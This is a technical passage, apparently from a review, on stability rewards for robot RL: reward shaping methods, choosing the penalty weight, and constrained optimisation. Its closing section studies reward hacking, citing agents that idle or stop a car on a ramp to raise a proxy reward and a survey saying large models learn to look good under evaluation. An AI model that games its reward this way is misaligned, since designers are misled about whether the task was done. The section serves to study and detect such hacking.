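In the simplest test, a server had to choose which of two queues to serve. A version of PPO without shaping kept making an obvious mistake in about 40 per cent of its actions: it served an empty queue while jobs waited in the other. Jobs arrive at random and attempts to serve them sometimes fail, so the agent has trouble telling good choices from bad ones. When the reward was shaped using V, the sum of the squared queue lengths, the agent quickly stopped making the mistake. After 100,000 steps, it had at most 20 jobs waiting with probability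 0.95.

The main experiments covered six queueing problems, and plain PPO was unstable in all of them. STOP was stable except where the load was so high that every method failed. In four of the six problems, it matched or beat MaxWeight, an established scheduling rule that starts with knowledge of how the queues behave.

Shaping was only partly responsible. In these experiments, STOP also compressed the queue lengths before feeding them to the neural network, so that the inputs for queues of 10 and 10,000 were closer together. On a harder version of the two-queue problem, STOP did much worse without compression, and compression without shaping didn't stabilise the queues.

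The choice of V mattered, although the theorem allows many choices. Pavse and colleagues defined V as the sum of the queue lengths, each raised to a power p, and tried values of p from 1 to 5. A moderate power such as 3 worked reasonably well everywhere. High powers magnify random fluctuations. When a queue grows from 100 jobs to 101, V rises by 201 for p = 2 and by about 510 million for p = 5.

For p = 1, the shaping term was too small next to the cost, so in the noisiest problems they replaced the cost c with −1/(c + 1). This substitution can change which policy is best. A steady queue of 3 jobs has a cost of −0.25 on the new scale, while a queue that is empty half the time and holds 10 jobs otherwise has an average cost of about −0.55. The second policy is therefore better on the new scale, even though its average queue is 5 jobs. The guarantee that shaping keeps the best policy the same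 still applies, but only to the new cost, which is not the one the designer cared about.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Few stability terms are differences of a potential. SMiRL's surprise reward, for example, depends on every state so far in the episode, not just the current one and the next. Several methods convert such rewards into a form that leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but researchers have tested them mainly on exploration bonuses.

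Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues, gives the agent the intrinsic reward as usual, then subtracts all of it at the last step, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a reward of 1 received 100 steps earlier means subtracting 2.73, because later amounts count for less. With a surprise reward, a motionless robot would collect its bonus throughout the episode and lose it all at the end, so lying still would gain it nothing overall.

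The method requires episodes that end and an intrinsic reward that doesn't depend on later actions. A surprise reward meets the second condition, but a reward that scored a state by how far the policy's trajectories diverge over the next 50 steps would not.

Taking back all the intrinsic reward at the end of an episode can teach the agent, at least for a while, that the last part of the episode is bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried a normalised version, which subtracts the average intrinsic reward from each intrinsic reward. Their more general method, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), takes back each intrinsic reward after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first.

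They tested the methods on a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The exploration bonus paid less each time the agent returned to a position, but it still made dawdling worthwhile. These are the results for the largest bonus, with γ = 0.995:

| Intrinsic reward | Training steps until reliable (millions) | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
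| None | Never | 634.8 |
| Bonus, unconverted | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 1.67 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 | 35.7 |

With the unconverted bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal by a slow route. With most of the converted versions, it learned faster and came closer to optimal, but with plain PBIM it never learned the task, even though plain PBIM has the same guarantee. The guarantee concerns which policy is best, and a training algorithm may still fail to find that policy.

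An earlier robotics experiment used almost the same formula as GRM with D = 1. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Self-adaptive LSAC-PID Approach based on Lyapunov Reward Shaping for Mobile Robots*, trained a simulated robot to follow a line. They took the negative of the task reward as their Lyapunov function and added

λ × (current task reward − previous task reward / γ)

With λ = 1, the success rate settled at 89 per cent from episode 1,058, compared with 84 per cent from episode 1,220 without shaping. The robot also completed the path in 1,023 steps instead of 1,311. The potential depends on the previous action as well as the state, so the 1999 theorem doesn't apply directly. But the discounted terms cancel over a long run, so it is plausible that the gain came from faster learning rather than a different optimum.

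### Longer episodes and two more methods

The amounts PBIM subtracts to cancel earlier bonuses become enormous when episodes are long. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent must explore for a long time before it scores. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the start then requires subtracting an amount on the order of 10¹⁹ at the end. Although PBIM's conversion is meant to prevent reward hacking, the agent almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point. GRM did best with the shortest delay, D = 1, but even then the agent scored significantly less than it did with the unconverted bonus.

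Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues published in 2022, gives the intrinsic reward a weight that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the optimal policies are those of the original task. The method works only if enough training time remains for the agent to unlearn any bad behavior.

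Forbes and colleagues adapted PIES for Montezuma's Revenge so that the bonus's weight fell to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped sharply as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The same could happen with a stability term. Once its weight is zero, a robot has no incentive to keep a stable gait unless doing so also increases the task reward.

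Forbes and colleagues' own method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), keeps the intrinsic reward and corrects it only when it would change which actions look good. The agent learns two separate sets of estimates, one for the task and one for the intrinsic reward F. For each action, it calculates

Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

In this formula, V_E and V_I are the expected task return and intrinsic return under the current policy, not Lyapunov functions. Q_E is the expected task return after taking the action. If the action is worse for the task than the current policy (Q_E < V_E), the method adds Ω minus a tiny margin to F whenever that lowers F. If Q_E ≥ V_E, it adds Ω whenever that raises F.

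Suppose lying down earns an intrinsic reward of 3 but reduces the expected task return from 10 to 9, and the intrinsic return from later steps is the same either way. Then Ω = 1 − 3 = −2, and the method cuts the reward for lying down to just under 1. The robot now loses slightly more task return by lying down than it gains in intrinsic reward, so its total return is higher if it doesn't lie down. An intrinsic reward of 0.5 would have been too small to change the decision, so the method would not have reduced it.

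ADOPS works even if episodes never end, and it allows the intrinsic reward to depend on later actions. But its proof assumes accurate estimates, which an agent doesn't have early in training. It also assumes that the training algorithm won't converge to a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES, GRM and PBIM. A variant that phased in the corrections, to allow for poor early estimates, was the only version reported to beat the unconverted bonus by a statistically significant margin.

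### Why these methods can't stabilise an unstable optimum

Suppose a chaotic gait has a task return of 950 and a stable one has a return of 940. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both, so the chaotic gait's return is still 10 higher.

Shaping can still change how the agent learns. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial value estimates. A good Lyapunov function is therefore a good first guess about which states are valuable. The queueing experiments fit this description because the optimal policy was already stable and the agent only needed help finding it. If a robot's best gait is chaotic, a better first guess won't make the gait stable once training is complete.

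Shaping doesn't favour stability even when two gaits are equally good at the task. If both earn 950, both are optimal, and a method that preserves every optimal policy has to give them equal total reward. In its ideal form, ADOPS would remove a preference for the stable gait by raising the intrinsic reward for the other gait until their totals match.

### Breaking ties in favour of stability

When a stable gait and a less stable one are equally good at the task, a designer who wants the stable gait can accept a weaker guarantee. The policy that is optimal under the combined reward must still be optimal for the task, but other task-optimal policies may stop being optimal. An ordinary stability term can meet this requirement if its weight is small enough.

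Suppose there are finitely many policies. Let J be a policy's task return and S its stability return, and let the agent maximise J + βS. Two numbers determine how large β can be:

- the gap, which is the difference between the best task return and the next-best one
- the range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest stability returns

Switching from a task-optimal policy to any worse one loses at least the gap in task return. The stability term can make up for at most β × range. If

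β < gap / range

then the loss is always greater than the gain, so the winner must be one of the task-optimal policies. These all have the same J, so the one with the highest S wins.

For example, a stability term limited to values between 0 and 1 per step has a range of at most 1,000 in an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps. If the gap in task return between the best and next-best policies is 5, any positive β under 0.005 selects the most stable of the task-optimal policies. At β = 0.004, a difference in stability can add at most 4 to the return, which is less than the 5 lost on the task. At β = 0.01, a policy that gives up 5 points of task return would win only if it scored more than 500 points higher on stability.

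The range has to be finite. For a Gaussian surprise reward, the minimum standard deviation described earlier does not ensure this, because very surprising states can still earn arbitrarily low rewards. The designer also has to limit the reward from below.

A weight this small may also have little effect on training. At β = 0.004, the most stable gait earns at most 4 points more than the least stable one, while returns can vary by far more between training runs. The agent could easily settle on an unstable gait and never find a slightly better policy.

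The bound is also less useful for neural networks, because their parameters vary continuously. There are usually policies whose task return is only slightly below the best, so the gap is effectively zero and any positive β may reduce task return. But the policy that maximises J + βS can't lose more task return than it gains from the stability term, and that gain is at most β times the range of S. With β = 0.004 and a range of 1,000, the optimal policy gives up no more than 4 points of task return out of a possible 1,000. A larger β can increase stability, but it also raises this limit.

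## Choosing the weight against the task reward

The tie-breaking bound protects the task, but the weights it allows are often too small to make the robot noticeably steadier. A larger weight can do so, but above a certain value the idle policy earns more reward than a working one. This value is easy to calculate, and it explains much of why the usual methods for choosing β succeed or fail.

### The break-even weight

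Let T be a policy's task reward per step and S its stability reward per step. Working earns more than idling if

T_work + β · S_work > T_idle + β · S_idle

An idle agent gives up T_work − T_idle and gains β times S_idle − S_work. The two sides are equal at

β* = (T_work − T_idle) / (S_idle − S_work)

Suppose a trained walker earns 0.9 per step from the task and incurs a stability penalty of 0.5, while a robot that stands still earns 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.02. These figures are invented, but standing still often earns some task reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a walking reward of exp(−(v − v_target)²) for speeds below the target. With a target of 1.2 metres per second, a robot that stands still earns 0.24 out of a possible 1.

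For the trained walker,

β* = (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 1.46

Now take the same robot halfway through training, when it lurches forward, earns 0.25 and incurs a penalty of 0.8. Its break-even weight is

β* = (0.25 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.02) ≈ 0.064

which is about 23 times lower. The table shows the total reward per step at three weights.

| Policy | Task reward | Penalty | Total at β = 0.05 | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 2 |
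|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained walker | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Half-trained walker | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.210 | −0.55 | −1.35 |
| Standing still | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.199 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Lying down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weight can stop the agent from learning to walk even when the finished walk would earn more than standing still. At β = 1, the trained walker earns more than twice as much as the standing robot. But most learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, so an agent that begins by standing has to go through something like the half-trained walk first, which earns −0.55. Its early attempts at walking lower its reward, so it learns to stand still instead.

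The break-even weight depends on the idle policy. The trained walker breaks even with standing at a weight of 1.46 and with lying down at 1.8, so as the weight rises, standing outscores walking before lying down does. A designer should test several idle policies and treat the smallest break-even weight as the limit.

If falling ends the episode, the comparison has to use returns over the whole episode. Suppose the half-trained walker falls after 200 steps, while the standing robot lasts for all 1,000. Without discounting, the walker collects a task return of 50 and the standing robot collects 200. Standing still therefore gives the higher return even at β = 0, and any stability penalty widens the gap.

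### Matching magnitudes

The easiest way to choose β is to scale the stability term until it is about as large as the task reward. Berseth and colleagues did this with their surprise reward, but on tasks where surprise and failure tend to go together. The exact weight probably mattered less there than it would for a robot that can avoid surprise by standing still. Matching the sizes of the two terms does at least prevent large errors of scale, such as a penalty a thousand times larger than the task reward.

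The rule sets the weight too high for the invented walker. Matching a task reward of 0.9 to a penalty of 0.5 gives β = 1.8, which is above the break-even weight of 1.46. More generally, if an idle policy earns no reward and incurs no penalty, as is often the case for a robot lying on the floor, the matched weight equals the break-even weight, because the trained walker's reward and penalty cancel and both policies total zero.

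Matching the sizes of the two rewards is unreliable because the best policy depends on how rewards differ between policies, not on how large they are. Suppose a surprise reward averages −10 per step for walking and −9 for standing. Matching its size to the task reward's gives β = 0.09, although the break-even weight is 0.7. If the designer adds 9.5 to the surprise reward, the averages become −0.5 and 0.5, and matching gives β = 1.8. In episodes of fixed length, adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best, yet it has moved the matched weight from far below the break-even weight to far above it.

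In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) varied the size of a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, random network distillation (RND), in Atari video games. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved the score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge, and no single ratio helped consistently. In James Bond, a bonus larger than the task reward did better than a small one, even though researchers regard the game as easy to explore and one would therefore expect a small bonus to suffice. These results are for exploration bonuses rather than stability terms, but they give little reason to trust magnitude as a guide to choosing the weight.

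A designer can still use matching to find a rough starting weight, but it would be better to measure how much each reward differs between a working policy and an idle one. This takes hardly more effort and gives the break-even weight directly.

### Sweeping the weight

A sweep trains a separate policy at each of several weights and plots task return against stability. The designer can then pick a point by eye, usually just before the task return starts to fall steeply. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' results for the four-legged Ant, for example, the return fell steeply at the larger weights. Unlike a single training run, a sweep shows the tradeoff, and it requires no theory about the robot.

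Testing many weights takes a lot of training time. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught BRUCE, a 70 cm humanoid robot, to walk, and each run took about four hours to converge. At that speed, testing nine weights with ten random seeds each would take 15 days on one machine. They tried nine weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, for a penalty on motor energy and found no good compromise. Small weights didn't reduce energy use, while large ones made the robot unstable and prone to falling.

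A sweep can fail even when a good policy exists, because each point shows only the policy that training found at that weight, which may be far from the best one. If the invented walker trains at β = 1 from the start, it may well end up standing still. The plot would then suggest that β = 1 is too high, even though walking would score higher than standing still at that weight.

Some compromises also can't be reached with a fixed weight. Suppose a slow walk earns 0.5 with a penalty of 0.3. It beats the fast walk only if β is above 2, and it beats standing still only if β is below 1.07. No weight satisfies both conditions, so even with perfect training, a sweep would jump from fast walking to standing and never produce the slow walk. A designer who sees a sudden jump should consider changing the stability term or setting a limit on it, since testing more weights around the jump won't help.

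### Learning the task first

If the penalty causes trouble only while the policy is half-trained, the designer can keep its weight low until that stage is over. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, did this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot moved unnaturally when penalties on joint torque and speed were low, and stood still when they were high. The researchers explain that standing is already a good local optimum when movement is heavily penalized.

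Hwangbo and colleagues multiplied the penalties by a factor k that starts at 0.3 and rises towards 1. After each training iteration, k becomes k^0.997, so it reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.77 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The terms that describe the task, such as the error in the robot's speed, keep their full weight throughout. The starting value has to be low enough to prevent the robot from standing still, and they recommend checking this by watching the first hundred iterations. For the invented walker with a final weight of 1, a start of 0.3 would be too high, because the half-trained walk breaks even at a weight of 0.064.

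ANYmal walked on real ground and beat its own speed record by 25 per cent. But the method also included a learned model of the motors, so the record isn't a test of the curriculum alone.

A more direct test comes from Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. They write the total reward as

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

where the behaviour reward covers things like smoothness and effort. In terms of β, a share of w = 0.25 is a weight of 0.33, w = 0.5 is a weight of 1, and w = 0.75 is a weight of 3. The training has two stages:

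1. Train with w = 0 and store both rewards separately for every step.
2. Keep checking whether the agent has learned the task well enough to switch.
3. After the switch, raise w steadily to its target over 200,000 steps.
4. Whenever the agent learns from a stored step, recalculate the total reward with the current w.

The last step lets the agent keep using its early experience after the reward has changed. It also restricts the method to algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as SAC and TD3. PPO, which learns from fresh data, couldn't use it.

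Freitag and colleagues compared three criteria for the switch. The first is met when the policy's training loss stays below a fixed value, and the second when the average task reward reaches 0.5. Both values depend on the environment, and in a task with a swimming fish the agent never reached either, so the second stage never began. The third criterion is met when progress levels off. The slope of a line fitted to recent task rewards, using a method that reduces the influence of outliers, must stay below 0.001, and the average reward must be at least 1.5 times that of a random policy. Without the second condition, the flat stretch before learning begins would also trigger the switch.

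All the criteria for when to switch to the full reward gave similar results, except a fixed switch after 250,000 steps, which was too early but still did better than training on the full reward from the start. Raising w instantly worked almost as well as raising it gradually.

These are the main results for the criterion based on levelling off, averaged over SAC and TD3:

| Test | Target w | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
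|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Control Suite tasks | 0.5 | Task reward per step | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| 4 robot-arm tasks (ManiSkill3) | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The agents gave up some good behaviour in exchange. On the Control Suite, the combined reward rose from 0.637 to 0.690, which means the behaviour reward fell from about 0.86 to 0.79. That seems a good trade-off, since agents that did very little probably earned much of the original behaviour reward.

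The scores on individual tasks support this suspicion. The behaviour reward printed for the Control Suite is a penalty on the size of the actions, which can't be positive, so the experiments must have added a constant to it. If that constant was 1, an agent that did nothing would earn a combined reward of 0.5. Plain SAC and TD3 earned between 0.42 and 0.47 on the Walker and Cheetah running tasks and the finger-spinning task. Training in two stages raised the finger-spinning score to 0.77 for TD3 and 0.83 for SAC. But TD3 stayed at 0.46 on the Cheetah task, so learning the task first doesn't always solve the problem.

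In the robot-arm tasks, the behaviour reward penalises changes in the actions, changes in joint speed and the size of the actions. As w rose above 0.25, success fell with two stages as well, though it stayed clearly above the baseline. At w = 0.75, both methods succeeded almost 0 per cent of the time. A weight of 3 was probably above the break-even weight even for the finished policy, in which case learning the task first only delays when the agent stops doing it.

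The bonus for completing a task may need to be left unscaled. Freitag and colleagues gave the mobile robot 10 points for reaching its goal and kept this bonus outside the formula so that it always counted in full. When they moved it inside, a target of w = 0.5 halved the bonus in the second stage, and the SAC agent got more reward by collecting the behaviour rewards without completing the task.

The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the experiments used only simulated robots and three random seeds per environment. Freitag and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of autonomous trucks by Pathare and colleagues, who added reward terms in three stages and found the curriculum largely ineffective. The designer still has to choose the final weight, though using two stages makes this easier by widening the range of usable weights.

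### Setting a limit on instability

A designer may find it easier to state what the robot must achieve than what a unit of stability is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning turns such a requirement into a weight that adjusts itself during training. There are two ways to set it up:

- maximise the task reward, subject to a limit on the stability penalty
- minimise the stability penalty, subject to a floor on the task reward

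A penalty limit and a task floor can lead to very different behaviour if the designer sets them badly. For the invented walker, a penalty limit of 0.5 allows the fast walk, but a limit of 0.1 leaves only standing or lying down, so the agent will stand still and satisfy the constraint perfectly. A task floor above 0.2 excludes both idle policies, however little penalty they incur. But if the floor is higher than the agent can reach, the stability term will have almost no influence.

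With a penalty limit b, the agent trains on

task reward − λ × (penalty − b)

where λ, called the multiplier, plays the role of β. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured penalty − b))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose b = 0.3, η = 0.5 and λ starts at 0.

1. The robot's average penalty is 0.8, so λ rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25.
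2. The robot trains with that weight and its penalty falls to 0.5, so λ rises to 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.35.

If the penalty then falls to 0.2, the weight λ drops to 0.30 because the robot is steadier than the limit requires. λ settles when the penalty equals the limit, or falls to zero if the robot meets the limit even with no weight on the penalty.

A multiplier can also fail in this example. The half-trained walker gets the same return from walking as from standing still at a weight of 0.064, so raising the weight to 0.25 in the first step could make it learn to stand still. A much smaller η gives the agent time to learn the task while the penalty is still small, much as a curriculum does.

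Huang and colleagues used this approach for BRUCE. They limited the energy of the leg motors to 60 joules over a 24-second walk at 0.1 metres per second, and set a second limit on how much the left and right legs could differ in their responses. Both multipliers started at zero and had a step size of 0.001. (The update printed in the paper has a minus sign where the plus should be, which would make energy cheaper whenever the robot used too much of it.)

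Over ten random seeds, the robot consistently reached the energy limit and rarely fell. On the real robot, the policy used about 2.3 times less energy than one trained with PPO and a fixed penalty, and about 6 times less than a conventional controller that plans its steps with a physical model. An energy penalty differs from a stability reward, but both favour holding still.

The limit itself did little to make BRUCE walk. The robot's reward for matching the commanded speed is proportional to exp(−10e²), where e is the error in metres per second. When the commanded speed is 0.1 m/s, a robot standing still receives 90 per cent of the maximum for that reward. Most of the incentive to walk must have come from other terms, such as rewards for lifting the feet. A designer who sets a penalty limit should check that the task reward clearly favours doing the task over doing nothing, because the limit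 does not provide that incentive.

Huang and colleagues' method still needs some tuning, although they say it avoids extensive tuning. The search for the energy limit took about four hours, and they chose higher limits of 70 and 80 joules for faster walking. But a limit in joules is much easier to guess than a weight, because the designer can measure how much energy an existing controller uses. Training also became harder as they added constraints, so they kept only two and left the other requirements, including smooth actions, in the reward with fixed weights.

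Freitag and colleagues object to constraints because smoothness and energy use have no natural threshold. Once a robot meets its limit, the constraint gives it no further incentive to move more smoothly, even if it could do so without losing task reward. The objection is fair when the designer wants as much stability as possible, but weaker when there is a known threshold, such as the current above which a motor overheats.

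### Setting a floor on the task

In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop robots from switching rapidly between extreme motor commands. They minimised the force of the commands while requiring an average task reward of at least 0.9 per step. They applied this to swinging up a pole and to a simulated humanoid that had to stand or walk.

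The multiplier now weights the task reward, and β is its reciprocal. An untrained agent falls far short of the floor, so the multiplier grows and training concentrates on the task. Once the agent reaches the floor, the multiplier shrinks and the penalty begins to affect training. The agent therefore learns the task first without a separate curriculum.

If the agent takes a long time to reach the floor, the multiplier can become so large that it destabilises training. Bohez and colleagues therefore divided both parts of the reward by λ + 1. With λ = 9, the task gets 90 per cent of the weight and the penalty gets 10 per cent. They also capped the multiplier and started training with almost all the weight on the task.

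The floor has to be a reward the agent can reach. When Young and Pugeault trained Dreamer V3 to make the Walker run, it earned about 0.65 per step. A floor of 0.9 would probably have kept the multiplier at its cap throughout training, so the agent would have learned almost nothing about stability.

Constraining the average task reward can also produce odd behaviour. Suppose the invented walker has a task floor of 0.5. The slow walk meets it with a penalty of 0.3. But a robot that walks fast 43 per cent of the time and otherwise stands still also averages 0.5, with a penalty of only about 0.23, ignoring any penalty for starting and stopping. Bohez and colleagues make the same point about a robot whose speed fluctuates around the required minimum. They learn a separate multiplier for each state, so that the agent has to expect enough future task reward from every state it visits. This can be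 impossible in some states, such as when a pendulum is still swinging up, so the floor may have to vary between states too.

They also trained policies that take the floor as an input. After training, the designer can change that input to get more speed or less effort from the same policy. If this works well for a given robot, one training run replaces a whole sweep.

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further and sets the ordinary task reward to zero. The designer writes every goal, including the task, as a constraint, and the multipliers set the balance between them. The designer no longer has to choose β, but has to find a sensible threshold for every goal. GIFT also drops the task reward, but it relies on a reference trajectory to preserve the task instead of an explicit constraint.

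### Using the best task return as the floor

If the designer doesn't know what task return to require, the agent can estimate it. Chen and colleagues' Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) trains two policies side by side. One maximises the task reward alone, and the other maximises the task reward plus an intrinsic reward. The second policy must get as much task reward as the first.

The second policy trains on

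(1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward

so the weight of the intrinsic reward relative to the task is 1/(1 + α). When the second policy falls behind on the task, α rises. For example, suppose α is 1, the task-only policy has a return of 100 and the other has a return of 80. With a step size of 0.01, α rises by 0.01 × 20 to 1.2, and the relative weight of the intrinsic reward falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Training two policies would normally require twice as much data, so EIPO uses the trajectories of one to estimate the return of the other, which works only if the two behave similarly.

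Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with the RND bonus. Across all the games, they measured the probability that a run with one method scores higher than a run with another. A fixed bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring training on the task reward alone, so it was no better overall. EIPO had a probability of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67. It also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games the bonus lost influence during training, but in Carnival it gained influence late and the score jumped.

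Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could balance other kinds of added reward, which would include stability terms. But its gains were less consistent when they replaced RND with another exploration bonus, possibly because α's starting value and step size need to suit the reward. A stability term also has to keep affecting the final policy, unlike an exploration bonus.

If EIPO worked perfectly, it would use stability only to break ties between policies with equal task return, so it would never accept a small loss of task return for a large gain in stability. A designer who wants that exchange could require, say, 95 per cent of the task-only return instead of all of it. The Atari experiments don't test this extension.

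### A procedure for choosing

The right method depends mostly on what the designer already knows about the robot and its job.

1. Train a policy on the task reward alone and save copies of it during training. Record the task return and the stability return of each copy, and of several idle policies. If the finished policy is already stable enough, leave β at zero.
2. Calculate the break-even weight for the finished policy and for the half-trained copies. If the finished policy's weight is so low that the stability term would hardly matter below it, redesign the term so that idling scores worse.
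3. If the hardware sets a known limit, such as a maximum motor current, maximise the task subject to that limit. First make sure that at least one working policy can meet it.
4. If the job sets a known minimum, such as a walking speed, maximise stability subject to that floor. Set it well above the task return of every idle policy and no higher than the task-only policy has achieved.
5. If there is no natural limit or floor, sweep a few weights below the finished policy's break-even weight. For any weight above the break-even weight of the half-trained copies, train on the task first and add the stability term later.
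6. If none of the weights gives an acceptable compromise, try a task floor at a fixed fraction of the task-only return, such as 95 per cent, and lower it until the robot is stable enough or the loss of task return becomes unacceptable.

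## How stability rewards are exploited and how to detect it

If the stability term's weight is below the break-even value, a robot gets more reward for doing the task than for idling. But it can still exploit the term by ending its run early, shaking in places the term doesn't measure, or stopping the things around it from moving. A designer can seldom prevent all of these exploits in advance, so the trained policy needs an audit.

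### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent trains on. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

where J is the expected return. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

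For the invented walker from the discussion of weights, the half-trained walk at β = 1 earns more task reward than standing still (0.25 against 0.2) but a lower total (−0.55 against 0.18). The combined reward is therefore hackable if the designer cares only about the task. The finished walk still has the highest total, 0.40, so training may turn out fine. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking.

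Their main theorem is that when an agent can choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies in the same order as the true reward or give them all the same return. This is because a return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them. If two rewards weight the visits differently, some small change of policy will raise one return and lower the other.

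Suppose the true return is the distance walked, and the proxy is distance minus 0.5 per jolt. A change that adds 1 metre and 3 jolts improves the true return by 1 but lowers the proxy by 0.5. Now suppose the designer wants distance minus 0.5 per jolt but sets the weight to 0.6. A change that adds 1 metre and 1.8 jolts improves the true return by 0.1 but lowers the proxy by 0.08. The definition is so strict that even a slightly wrong weight makes the reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for nearly optimal policies, so looking only at those doesn't help.

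Potential-based shaping passes the test because it preserves the whole ranking of policies. A stability weight also passes if it is small enough that it only breaks ties, but such a weight seldom exists for a neural network because the network's behaviour varies continuously.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It doesn't directly cover a surprise reward, which depends on the whole episode, but this is not evidence that a surprise reward is safer.

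Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more practical definition. They count training on a proxy as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as one the designer already trusts. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, which excludes rewards that were never sensible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one.

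For a stability term, the natural base policy is the one trained on the task alone. The task return under the robot's working conditions, including pushes and sensor noise, is a better true reward than the ordinary task return. With the ordinary return, any sacrifice for stability would count as hacking. A penalty on jolts probably correlates with the return under working conditions as long as the robot is walking, since a stumble both jolts the robot and slows it down. The correlation breaks down when the robot lies on the floor, because it then avoids jolts but makes no progress.

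### More capable agents exploit more

A stability term that works for one agent may fail for a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated problems: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the video game River Raid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as capability rose, suddenly in four of those cases.

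In the clearest example, a car has to merge onto a highway. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but left the stopped car's passengers stuck on the ramp.

The precision of the agent's actions mattered as well as network size. In the traffic problem, letting the agent choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. A robot with a faster or more precise controller might likewise find exploits that a slower or less precise one couldn't carry out.

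Pan and colleagues also sorted their proxies by type of error, and the counts are useful for anyone designing a stability term.

| Error in the proxy | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different quantities for the same goal | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that choosing the wrong stability term is more dangerous than choosing a somewhat wrong weight. Wrong weights can still do harm. In River Raid, the true reward favored smooth movement and long survival, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Using larger networks with this proxy did not lower the true reward, but longer training raised it at first and then lowered it.

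Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, both early in training and at the end. A designer who sees task reward and stability rise together for the first million steps therefore can't conclude that they will continue to.

More recently, Freitag and colleagues report that their robots sometimes collected smoothness and effort rewards without learning the task. In some of those cases, the combined reward was higher than with the two-stage training that puts the task first. For large models, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that hacking rarely looks like a complete collapse of the task, and that the model instead learns to look good under evaluation. The counterpart in robotics would be a walker that shuffles just fast enough to pass its speed test, which is harder to detect than one that lies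 on the floor.

### Idling

An idle policy exploits a stability reward by avoiding the movements it penalizes. The car on the ramp is a documented case of idling, though it was rewarded for speed, not stability. Partial idling is probably more common than complete stillness. For example, a robot may take tiny steps, or work for a while and then stop.

When an agent exploits a stability reward by idling, its stability score approaches that of a robot doing nothing, while a simple measure of work, such as distance covered, drops. The total reward rises as the agent learns to idle, so it won't reveal the problem. Averages can also hide it, so a designer should also look at how the work is spread over the run.

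### Ending the episode early

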